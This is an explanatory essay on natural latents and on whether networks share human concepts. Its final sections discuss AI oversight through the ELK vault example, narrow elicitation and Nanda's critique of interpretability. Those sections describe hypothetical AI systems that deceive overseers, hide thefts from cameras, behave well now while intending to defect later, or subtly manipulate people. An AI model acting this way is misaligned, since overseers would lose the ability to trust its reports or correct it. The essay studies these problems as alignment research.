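An earlier explainer, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, illustrates the two conditions with a pair of drawings. Alice draws green and purple lines at random and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines satisfy mediation because they are all that the drawings share. They also satisfy redundancy because all of them are visible in each drawing. Alice's whole drawing would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could recover her purple lines from Bob's drawing.

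Temperature is the standard physical example. When two pockets of gas are in equilibrium, measuring one gives a very precise estimate of the other's temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one pocket give practically no further information about those in the other.

### Why the translation works

The main theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's mediating latent, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

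Suppose first that Alice's latent, $\Lambda_A$, is natural, so she can compute it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and get the same answer. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything Alice computes from $X_1$ is independent of anything she computes from $X_2$. $\Lambda_A$ must then be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single fixed value. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

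The other direction uses Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could choose the raw observation $X_1$, because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once he knows $X_1$. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could equally choose $X_2$, so it must also be a function of $X_2$ alone. Together, these two requirements form the redundancy condition.

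Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but Alice's may not determine Bob's, because Bob may track a great deal that Alice doesn't. Each is guaranteed to determine the other only if both are natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, her natural concepts can be recovered from the network's latent, but the network's other concepts may not be expressible in hers.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more in practice. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once Bob knows his latent. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains, on average, after seeing only one of the two parts. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most

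$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

To see why, suppose that Bob looks at $X_2$ as well as his own latent, $\Lambda_B$. At most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ of uncertainty about Alice's latent, $\Lambda_A$, then remains. Looking at $X_2$ can't have removed much uncertainty either, because $X_1$ determines $\Lambda_A$ to within another $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, and $X_2$ provides at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ of information about $X_1$ once $\Lambda_B$ is known. Small failures of the conditions therefore cause only small failures of translation.

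### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and treats the first 500 flips as $X_1$ and the last 500 as $X_2$. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because the share of heads in either half is typically within about two percentage points of the true bias.

The bound depends heavily on how Alice divides the flips. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so treating each of the 1,000 flips as a separate observation would give a poor bound. Wentworth and Lorell make this point about a die and recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

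The worked calculation uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Alice's latent is whether the first batch came out mostly heads or mostly tails. The second batch almost always gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about Alice's latent. Bob's latent is the bias itself, which has a mediation error of zero. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority to within $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

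In this calculation the majority is redundant but is not a natural latent, because it falls well short of mediation. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and 2.9 of those remain once Alice knows the majority, because the majority doesn't distinguish a slightly bent coin from one that nearly always lands heads. Recording which of ten equal bands the share of heads falls into would reduce the remaining information to about 1 bit, but would raise the redundancy error to about 0.44 bits, because a coin near the edge of a band can fall on different sides of it in the two batches. Bigger batches don't remove this trade-off, because they share finer information about the bias. Alice and Bob can reliably exchange a coarse idea of how biased the coin is, but the exchange becomes less reliable as the idea becomes more precise.

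The conditions fail outright if there is too little data. Suppose Alice knows that a coin lands on one side 90 percent of the time, but not which side, and she flips it just twice. Her latent is the side that the coin favours. Bob has never thought about bias. His model is that the first flip is fifty-fifty and that the second matches it 82 percent of the time. The two models make exactly the same predictions, since Alice's also gives a match with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. But Bob's latent is the first flip, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which side the coin favours. An exact natural latent doesn't exist here, because no quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from the first flip alone and also from the second alone. With two sets of 500 flips, either set would show almost beyond doubt which side the coin favours, and any model Bob could use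 would contain Alice's concept.

Requiring each part to determine the latent is demanding, and Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser requirement. In their "stochastic" version, given any one of the three variables (the latent and the two observations), the other two only have to be independent. According to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they adopted the strict definition after proving that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one does too. That proof had a fatal flaw, and they published a new one in August 2026. The result is useful because, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out, the looser kind is relatively easy to look for in data.

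### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, that they divide those parts in the same way, and that their latents account for everything the parts share. It doesn't establish whether a given person and a given network meet these conditions, or whether natural latents exist for the things an overseer cares about, so researchers have to investigate both questions empirically.

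The result also doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept in any useful sense. Bob's latent may be a raw recording of $X_1$, and a complete recording of a gas determines its temperature even if nothing in Bob computes a temperature. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect more. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to make its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, and a network's layers are often narrow compared with its input. But the paper presents them as intuitions, and the claim that minds converge depends mostly on them.

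### Information that nobody can use

The 2025 paper addresses one of the complaints Chan and colleagues had made earlier, which was that the early theorems described what happens at infinite distance. At that distance, even the rotation of a gear is an irrelevant detail, because nobody in another galaxy could detect it. The newer theorem includes explicit error bounds for finite systems.

Their complaint about encoding is still valid. Information theory measures whether one variable determines another, but ignores how hard it is to compute the second from the first. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function is one-to-one, its output determines its input, even though nobody can feasibly work out the input from it. A network's latent could determine a human concept in the same way, and a linear probe would find nothing.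 Wentworth accepted this criticism in full and said that it had become the main focus of the work. I think it is the most serious gap for using the theorem in oversight, because an auditor needs a translation that somebody can carry out.

Another problem is that whether information is redundant depends on which variables are used to describe a system. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always either both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists could describe the same pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass shows which side they are on, so under this description the information is no longer redundant.

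Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide things up, because causes act locally and no creature's senses deliver a blend of five distant patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, because describing a large group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is also reasonable physics. The 2025 theorem does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division. That assumption seems fair for two animals in a field, but less obviously so for a person who sees the field and a language model that only reads about it.

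### One summary or many concepts

Any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate the gear's speed of rotation, its temperature, or any mixture of the two, such as the speed plus three times the temperature. People use speed and temperature as concepts and would find the mixtures bizarre, but Chan and colleagues point out that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer them to the mixtures. The theory identifies all the redundant information without dividing it into concepts. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation, because any reversible recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent.

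*Condensation* introduces a wider audience to a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which tries to make the division. The theory allows many latents and ties each one to the group of observations it helps explain. The gear's speed also helps explain the motion of the next gear, while its temperature helps explain the warmth of the surrounding oil, so the two would be tied to different groups. Any two agents who achieve a perfect division end up with matching concepts, provided that each concept is taken together with the broader ones above it.

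Chan and colleagues advise readers to rely on examples and experiments rather than treat the theorems as significant evidence that minds converge. Wentworth had always described the hypothesis as mainly empirical, but by 2023 the project had run for about three years without a major test of it. He had planned an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment, so that researchers could apply it to the real world and check whether people recognised the results.

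### Does the agreement come from the world or from the minds?

Some sceptics accept that minds often share concepts but explain this by similarities between the minds rather than by the structure of the world. On their view, two systems converge when they have similar senses, memory limits and goals, and changing any of these can make their concepts diverge.

Two minds in the same world can form different concepts, most clearly when their goals differ. Suppose two programs can flip the colour of any square on a board of 36, where each square starts out black or white at random. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the border white and the centre black. Both programs see the whole board, but they have to be too short to list the right colour for every square. The first will probably develop a concept of the top half, and the second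 a concept of the border.

Defenders reply that each program could learn the other's concept, and would if it had a reason to. If the two programs played on one board, for example, each would need the other's concept to predict its opponent's next move. People can likewise learn what a honeybee's dance means to other bees. Sceptics answer that this took researchers years of deliberate study, and that a natural concept should not be so hard to learn.

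The theory of natural latents partly supports the sceptics here. The squares are random, so no part of the board carries information about any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. "Top half" is a useful concept only because of the scoring rule. Networks that learn mainly by prediction may have few concepts like this, but networks trained to win games or complete tasks could have many, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The view that machines form concepts people lack starts from cases like this.

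### Human values

The hypothesis is appealing partly because it might help specify what people want. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observes that human values are about latent variables in people's own models of the world. For example, someone who wants to save a forest cares about trees, not the positions of atoms. If "tree" is a natural latent, a network that predicts the same parts of the world well enough should contain the information needed to identify trees. A person could then refer to trees without defining them atom by atom.

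Even if the things people value are natural concepts, the values themselves may not be. Two people can mean the same thing by "liberty" and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. Their views may depend on instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, and on the culture each person grew up in. Wentworth has put the chance that the things people value are natural abstractions at 85 percent or more, but is less sure about values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

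However, people write laws, build hospitals and argue with each other because of their values, so anything that predicts human behaviour has to keep track of those values. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural in this way, when enough influential agents act on it. A network trained on human writing could then represent human values quite well, including where they conflict, but people would still have to decide which of those values it should act on.

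## The view that agreement is partial and that machines form concepts people lack

Learning human concepts is useful for a network trained on human writing, but it may not be for a network trained on something else. Some researchers therefore think that systems share concepts only to the extent that they develop under similar constraints, such as their senses, data, goals and resources. Others expect systems that become more capable than people to form concepts people don't have. These positions are compatible, but neither requires the other. For example, a bat presumably has concepts that people lack, even though it isn't more intelligent than they are.

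### Agreement from shared constraints

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that matters to a particular animal. Bees can't see red, but they can see ultraviolet light, which gives flowers an iridescence that people can't see. Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. A network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, training data and objective. They argue that the network's representations are a compromise between these constraints, and that two systems align where their constraints overlap.

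Some of these compromises would remain even if a system had far more data, because processing detail takes resources and time. A brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as the centre would have to be about ten times larger. An animal that sees a predator-shaped blur approaching does better to react quickly than to work out the details. Similarly, a network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and Bosch and colleagues say that neither has the better model of the world.

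Their disagreement with Huh and colleagues is partly philosophical. A realist holds that the world has one structure, independent of any observer, and that a good model matches it. A pragmatist judges a model by whether it captures the differences that matter for its user's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is, but not the position of every particle. If a capable system departs from the common representation, a realist would conclude that it hasn't finished learning, while a pragmatist would accept that it may have learned what it needed.

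Bosch and colleagues expect most alignment to be partial, meaning that some systems share some representations. But they accept that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all indicate that something solid is in the way.

Their main evidence is that differences between systems follow patterns. They argue that if every system were converging on the same optimum, the remaining differences should look like random error. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and closely related species have more similar patterns of brain connections than distantly related ones. Reading, or playing a lot of Pokémon as a child, can produce areas of the visual cortex that specialise in words or Pokémon characters. Among networks, standard image classifiers rely more on texture than people do. Agreement between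 people's brain activity also sets a limit on how well a network could match it, and networks seldom reach that limit, so they miss something that people have in common.

This shows that the differences are not all noise, but it is weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues, whose claim concerns systems that, unlike a bee, have plenty of capacity and data and do many different tasks. Limited systems could also differ from the optimum in systematic ways, because similar limits would produce similar shortfalls. A better test would be whether the differences persist as systems grow. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would arrive at human representations. They allow that one enormous network might combine every Umwelt, but they expect that it would need a way to select what is relevant and that only parts of it would resemble any one species. An auditor might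 then find human concepts in the network without knowing whether it used them for the decision being investigated.

The hypothesis also risks explaining any result after the fact, because agreement between two systems can always be attributed to overlapping constraints and disagreement to different ones. Researchers can test it only if they say in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on less human-centred data, including smell and echolocation, and varying their architectures and objectives. They expect to find several clusters of similar systems, whereas the universal view predicts one.

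### Convergence as in evolution

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, holds that learners arrive at the same concepts when they face the same pressures, provided that they share certain design features. Body shapes evolve in a similar way. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors looked very different. But the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas and have a very different body.

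Concepts that arise from more common pressures should then be more widely shared. Almost every learner has to compress its observations, so arithmetic and the idea of an object that keeps its shape should be very widespread. Learners that act at roughly human scale should also distinguish liquids from solids and recognise containers and paths. Only learners that study people, or learn from what people produce, should have concepts such as chairs, money and promises.

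Under the hypothesis, natural latents are one source of shared concepts, but not necessarily the main one. If honesty, for example, is natural in Wentworth's sense, capable networks trained in quite different ways should be able to learn it. If it is only convergent, a network could match people's judgements on every case they have checked, then diverge when its objective changes or when it optimises hard for whatever it classifies as honest. Both explanations predict agreement on ordinary cases, so that agreement doesn't show which is correct.

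Broader training data might not produce universal convergence. Its defenders can argue that a network trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together might have to find one representation that serves for all of them, but people would still have chosen the instruments and what to record. Physics also uses different concepts at different scales. Opticians can treat light as rays, but explaining interference requires waves. Explaining the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool takes some of both, because ray theory alone predicts infinite brightness there. A network trained on data from every scale might likewise learn a patchwork of concepts instead of a single representation.

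The point about physics is a weaker objection to shared concepts than it may appear, because physicists use both theories and know when to switch. People and a network could likewise share several partial theories and use each where it works.

### Concepts on the machine's side only

Hewitt and colleagues take their picture of overlapping sets from a 2022 keynote by Been Kim, one of their paper's three authors. If $M$ is what a machine represents and $H$ is what people represent, then $M\cap H$ is what both represent, $M-H$ is what only the machine represents, and $H-M$ is what only people represent. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim placed AlphaGo's move 37 in $M-H$ and proposed developing languages between people and machines to enlarge the overlap.

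In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim compared the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that is less than love, is never romantic and grows only with time. A foreigner has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it properly. The gap between people and machines could be wider, because machines don't share basics such as having a family or wanting to survive. Kim expects that when a machine surprises people, the cause will probably lie in $M-H$.

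Kim also blames a long run of failures in interpretability on researchers' assumption that $M$ equals $H$. Saliency maps, for instance, are meant to highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier's prediction. When Kim and others randomised a trained network's weights, its predictions became meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same. That is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence that the network had unfamiliar concepts, because a map that hardly depends on the weights would be just as useless for a network that used only human concepts.

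Strong performance doesn't establish that a machine has unfamiliar concepts either. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite, lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. A chess program could beat a grandmaster using only textbook ideas if it examined millions more positions. Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and study the other two sources together. They conjecture that people learn to expect certain concepts to matter in certain positions, while AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, lacks these expectations. Some of $M-H$ may therefore be familiar ideas applied where no person would think to apply them, which should be easier to teach than something wholly new.

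Hewitt and colleagues use the picture to argue against what they call automatic convergence, the idea that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. They agree that the overlap has expanded quickly, since models that could barely write a paragraph can now write poems and code. But they expect the gap to widen again as machines surpass people. They also doubt that people will ever be able to reason about some machine behaviour, such as when changing one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes a model's answer.

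The two sides may be talking about different quantities. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, 80 of which people share, and its successor has 1,000, 400 of which people share. The number of shared concepts has grown fivefold, but the shared proportion has fallen from 80 to 40 percent, and the number of unshared concepts has risen from 20 to 600. Nobody can count a network's concepts this precisely, but we can learn little about the size of $M-H$, the set of concepts that models have and people lack, from evidence that models have acquired more human concepts.

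The picture also shows $H$ as a single set, although people have different concepts. A concept in AlphaZero may be unknown to everyone, known to a handful of grandmasters, or obvious to any club player. People may still be able to understand a concept in $M-H$, and for an auditor, how hard it is to learn may matter more than whether somebody already has a word for it.

### Legibility could rise and then fall

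In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described a conjecture about how this difficulty changes as models improve. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, called the account "pretty accurate".

In Olah's conjecture, very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret because each coefficient can be read directly. Larger models are harder to interpret, which Olah attributes to their using confused approximations of concepts they can't yet express. As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer. For example, Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

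The rising part of the curve relies on much the same idea as Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis, that small networks learn only poor approximations. For models that exceed human performance, the conjecture conflicts with their view, or at least with the hope that people are already near the endpoint.

The decline in legibility need not be sudden. When a reader asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, Olah offered only "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah hoped that people could still understand them, and described the decline as useful abstractions taking more and more effort to learn. Olah had learned a great deal about telling dog breeds apart even from ordinary image networks. Hubinger suggested that the decline might only reflect the limits of an unaided human overseer, and that legibility could level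 off or keep rising for an overseer with AI assistance.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post, found the evidence weak. The concepts in better image classifiers look closer to human ones, but it is hard to be confident that they are without knowing how a network computes them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron, they often find one that looks like nothing recognizable. Filan also pointed out that understandable concepts can be hard to extract, as they are from human brains, so a model could be at the peak of the curve and still be very difficult to audit.

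Another difficulty is that the curve has a single axis for capability. A model may far exceed people at one task and fall short of them at another. Its concepts for the two tasks could then be on opposite sides of the peak.

### Good outputs from disordered internals

Kim and Olah both picture a network whose concepts are reasonably coherent, whether or not people share them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that ordinary training produces coherent concepts. They hypothesise that it tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles what should be one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. It is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a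 picture also change the leaves in the background. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent things from interfering with each other.

A small example, adapted from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, shows what fracture means. Two networks both compute the absolute value $|x|$. The unified network computes it once and then multiplies it by a weight $k$:

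$$h=\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0),\qquad y=k\,h$$

The fractured network treats positive and negative inputs separately:

$$y=a\max(x,0)+b\max(-x,0)$$

With $k=a=b=1$, the two networks give the same output for every input. Suppose both are then trained to double their output, using only positive examples. The unified network can do this by raising $k$ to 2, which also doubles the output for negative inputs. In the fractured network, $a$ rises to 2 but $b$ stays at 1, because $\max(-x,0)$ is zero for every positive example. Before this training, a linear probe for $|x|$ would succeed on both networks, since adding the two terms gives $|x|$ in either case. An auditor therefore can't use the probe to determine whether the network has a single mechanism.

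For their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site produced mutated versions of the networks that drew them. One of these networks drew a skull. The researchers gave a layered version of this network new random weights and used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull, and the result looked identical to the original.

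Because the only input is a position, the activity of every unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units' pictures were patchworks of irregular shapes, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing some individual weights in the bred network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing weights in the trained network distorted the skull.

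Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network had the same features but spread them across its units in a way that a rotation would reveal. The disorder persisted when they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and when they changed the weights in random directions.

The experiment shows clearly that behaviour doesn't determine how a network works inside, since the two networks agreed on practically every possible input. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the training examples covered the entire picture. The trained network never had to generalise, whereas a language model constantly has to handle text it hasn't seen. Training also didn't reward the network for using one half of the skull to draw the other. People had bred the tidy network by choosing pictures they liked, so it isn't surprising that its parts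 match features people can name.

Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence from language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but it may have had either a single mechanism for counting or separate mechanisms that covered more cases. Studies of network internals are more informative. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules, some for particular squares, and a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for sums of roughly that size. Such a collection of rules can be accurate without containing the concept a person would use.

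Later experiments suggest that the disorder depends on how the network is trained. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first when they were hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. The method also helped a small network built like a language model learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after 96. In the median run, it solved unseen problems after about a twelfth of the usual training. The ordinary network also developed regular patterns, but more slowly.

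*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that conventional training always produces entangled representations. The experiments use sequences generated by several independent processes at once. A network could represent every combination of the processes' states, which takes 242 dimensions in one experiment, or represent each process separately, which takes only 10. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned the separate form. This result concerns only entanglement. A network that keeps processes separate could still have several mechanisms for one of them.

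Tidy representations would not guarantee agreement either. Lehman and Stanley point out that the function $|x|$ matches a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. A network could represent data from that range neatly as either function, but the two behave quite differently outside it. Lehman and Stanley add that people can also understand the same subject in different but equally principled ways.

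Fracture would make a model harder to audit even if people could understand every piece. An auditor who found the mechanism a model uses to deceive customers about prices could not assume that the model uses the same mechanism to deceive its developers about test results.

### Where the predictions differ

All of these views are compatible with substantial agreement between models trained on the internet, so finding more of it won't show which is right. The table lists observations that could. The middle column uses the strong form of convergence, in which people are already close to the common endpoint, because weaker forms are compatible with some of the results in the right column.

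| Observation | Strong convergence predicts | Partial agreement or machine-only concepts predict |
|---|---|---|
| Models grow while their data, senses and goals stay different | Alignment keeps rising | Alignment levels off according to how far the constraints overlap |
| Differences that remain between capable systems | They shrink and look increasingly random | They persist and follow from known constraints |
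| Similarity to people as models pass human level | It rises or holds steady | It peaks and then falls |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Systems that agreed before still agree | Agreement breaks down, often in repeatable ways |
| Concepts extracted from superhuman systems | People recognise them or learn them from a few examples | Many are new, and learning them takes increasing effort |
| Share of a model's computation that people can state in their own concepts | It rises with capability | It stalls, or rises and then falls |
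| One human concept in different contexts | The same mechanism handles all of them | Several mechanisms do, so an intervention may work in only some contexts |

The last row tests the fracture hypothesis, and a model could fail that test even if it agrees closely with people on which things are similar. The third row needs particular care because capability and training data tend to change together. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and also never saw a human game. If its concepts differ from a grandmaster's, that could be because it plays better or because it learned from different games. Separating these explanations would require an equally strong network trained on human games.

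## Three views of what oversight needs from human concepts

Whether networks learn human concepts matters for oversight only if overseers depend on those concepts, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Some arguments imply that people cannot check a system whose concepts are foreign to them. Others imply that people need to translate only a few important facts into human concepts, or that they can rely mainly on the system's behavior.

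### Oversight needs shared concepts

The most demanding view can be set out as an argument:

1. To oversee a system, people must find out whether its actions have acceptable results, including results they can't observe.
2. People can ask about those results, and recognise a right answer, only in concepts they have.
3. If the system represents the results in other concepts, people can't tell an accurate report from one that merely matches what they would believe anyway.
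4. Therefore, oversight requires the system to share people's concepts.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), provides the best support for the claim about indistinguishable reports. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of devices, in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. But a plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake also produces a video that looks good.

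To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers harder ones correctly.

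Two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* gets its answer from the predictor's own representation of the world. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

| What happens | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
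|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which people can't label reliably because the video is misleading. If the training labels contain people's mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it makes the same ones.

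The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways around the problem. One idea in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. But a reporter could earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers.

Mismatched concepts undermine a more promising solution, which is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If the predictor already uses something like the concept of a diamond, that definition is short and the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor represents only atoms, or the fields that make up atoms, the definition gets longer but the human simulator doesn't. Once the definition is long enough, the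 human simulator is simpler than the translator and the penalty favours it instead. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which a network's calculations don't correspond to any concept that people would recognise.

One objection is that translation doesn't require shared concepts. A predictor that stores only coordinates has no concept of being in the vault, but a simple rule can use those coordinates to determine whether the diamond is there. And if the reporter's output indicates that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

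Defenders can reply that somebody still has to find the rule, and that this gets harder the more the two sets of concepts differ. This supports a weaker version of the view, that shared concepts make oversight easier but aren't necessary. Christiano and colleagues don't endorse the strict version either. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that some training method could solve the problem for every possible predictor.

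### Oversight needs only a few translated facts

A less demanding view starts from what people want to know:

1. A few facts, which people can already state, determine whether an AI's action is acceptable.
2. A capable system usually has the information that settles those facts, whatever concepts it uses.
3. People can find and check translations of those facts without translating everything else.
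4. Therefore, oversight can succeed even if most of the system's concepts stay foreign.

Christiano and colleagues defend something close to this under the name "narrow elicitation". They want correct answers only to questions that already make sense to people and have clear answers. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if nothing unusual has happened, but not if somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one. It doesn't have to explain the fields or how the swap worked. Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough because a good future shouldn't involve borderline cases of whether people are alive and well, and because people who are kept safe can work out the harder questions later.

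*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies the case where each human concept is a weighted sum of the model's features. In that case, people's judgements about the situations they understand are enough to settle the situations they don't, provided the ones they understand are varied enough.

The vault shows how demanding that condition is. Let $p$ be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if not, and let $h$ be 1 if a person watching the video would believe that it is there. Suppose the predictor represents both, and the reporter's answer is

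$$r=a\,p+(1-a)\,h$$

With $a=1$ this is the direct translator, and with $a=0$ it is the human simulator. Whenever people judge correctly, $p=h$, and the answer is right for every value of $a$, so no number of such examples would determine $a$. In a hidden theft, $p=0$ and $h=1$, so $r=1-a$, and one example with the correct label would be enough to determine $a$.

Developers can get such examples by having one person stage a theft that fools the others and then label it truthfully. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a real reporter could depart from this formula and simulate an unusually thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would pass all the staged tests and still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to add variety in another way, by training a language model under oversight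 of varying quality, telling it which level applies, and asking it in use to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

"Is this system deceiving us?" is harder to translate than the question about the diamond because it concerns the system's aims. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question about the outside world. An honest answer about the diamond would expose a deceptive plan even if nobody had located a concept of deception. But it would not expose a system that behaves well now and intends to stop later, since there is no bad outcome yet to ask about.

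More seriously, people may not know which facts belong on the list. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in someone's brain that influence which number the person picks when asked for a random one. Under their narrow standard, "randomness" would be an acceptable explanation, because people have no detailed account of such choices that the machines would contradict. An AI could in principle steer people through many influences of this kind. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the danger of subtle manipulation and hope to deal with it separately, partly by letting people decide which future versions of themselves to trust. That is reasonable as a research plan, but it means correct answers to the narrow questions wouldn't be enough on their own.

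### Oversight can rest mainly on behaviour

A third view gives human concepts a smaller part:

1. Reading a model's internal representations can't establish with high confidence that it isn't deceiving people.
2. Tests of behaviour and outputs are also unreliable, but they catch many faults and developers can strengthen them.
3. Several checks that fail for different reasons catch more than any one of them.
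4. Therefore, oversight should combine many checks, relying mainly on behaviour and checkable outputs, with interpretability as one aid among several.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for most of this in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The post responds to a common argument, which Nanda used to accept, that people have to look inside a deceptive AI because it can say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal calculations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had recently made a related case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers currently discover the tricks that make a model misbehave one by one, and Amodei hoped that looking inside the model would let them block all of these systematically.

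Nanda calls the common argument an isolated demand for rigour, because its proponents hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. The tools for reading representations also introduce errors. Proving that something is absent is harder still, since an auditor who understands 99 percent of a model can't rule out deception in the remaining 1 percent. A commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the part that people understand. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50 percent of the part of a model it addressed, even when that part was tiny.

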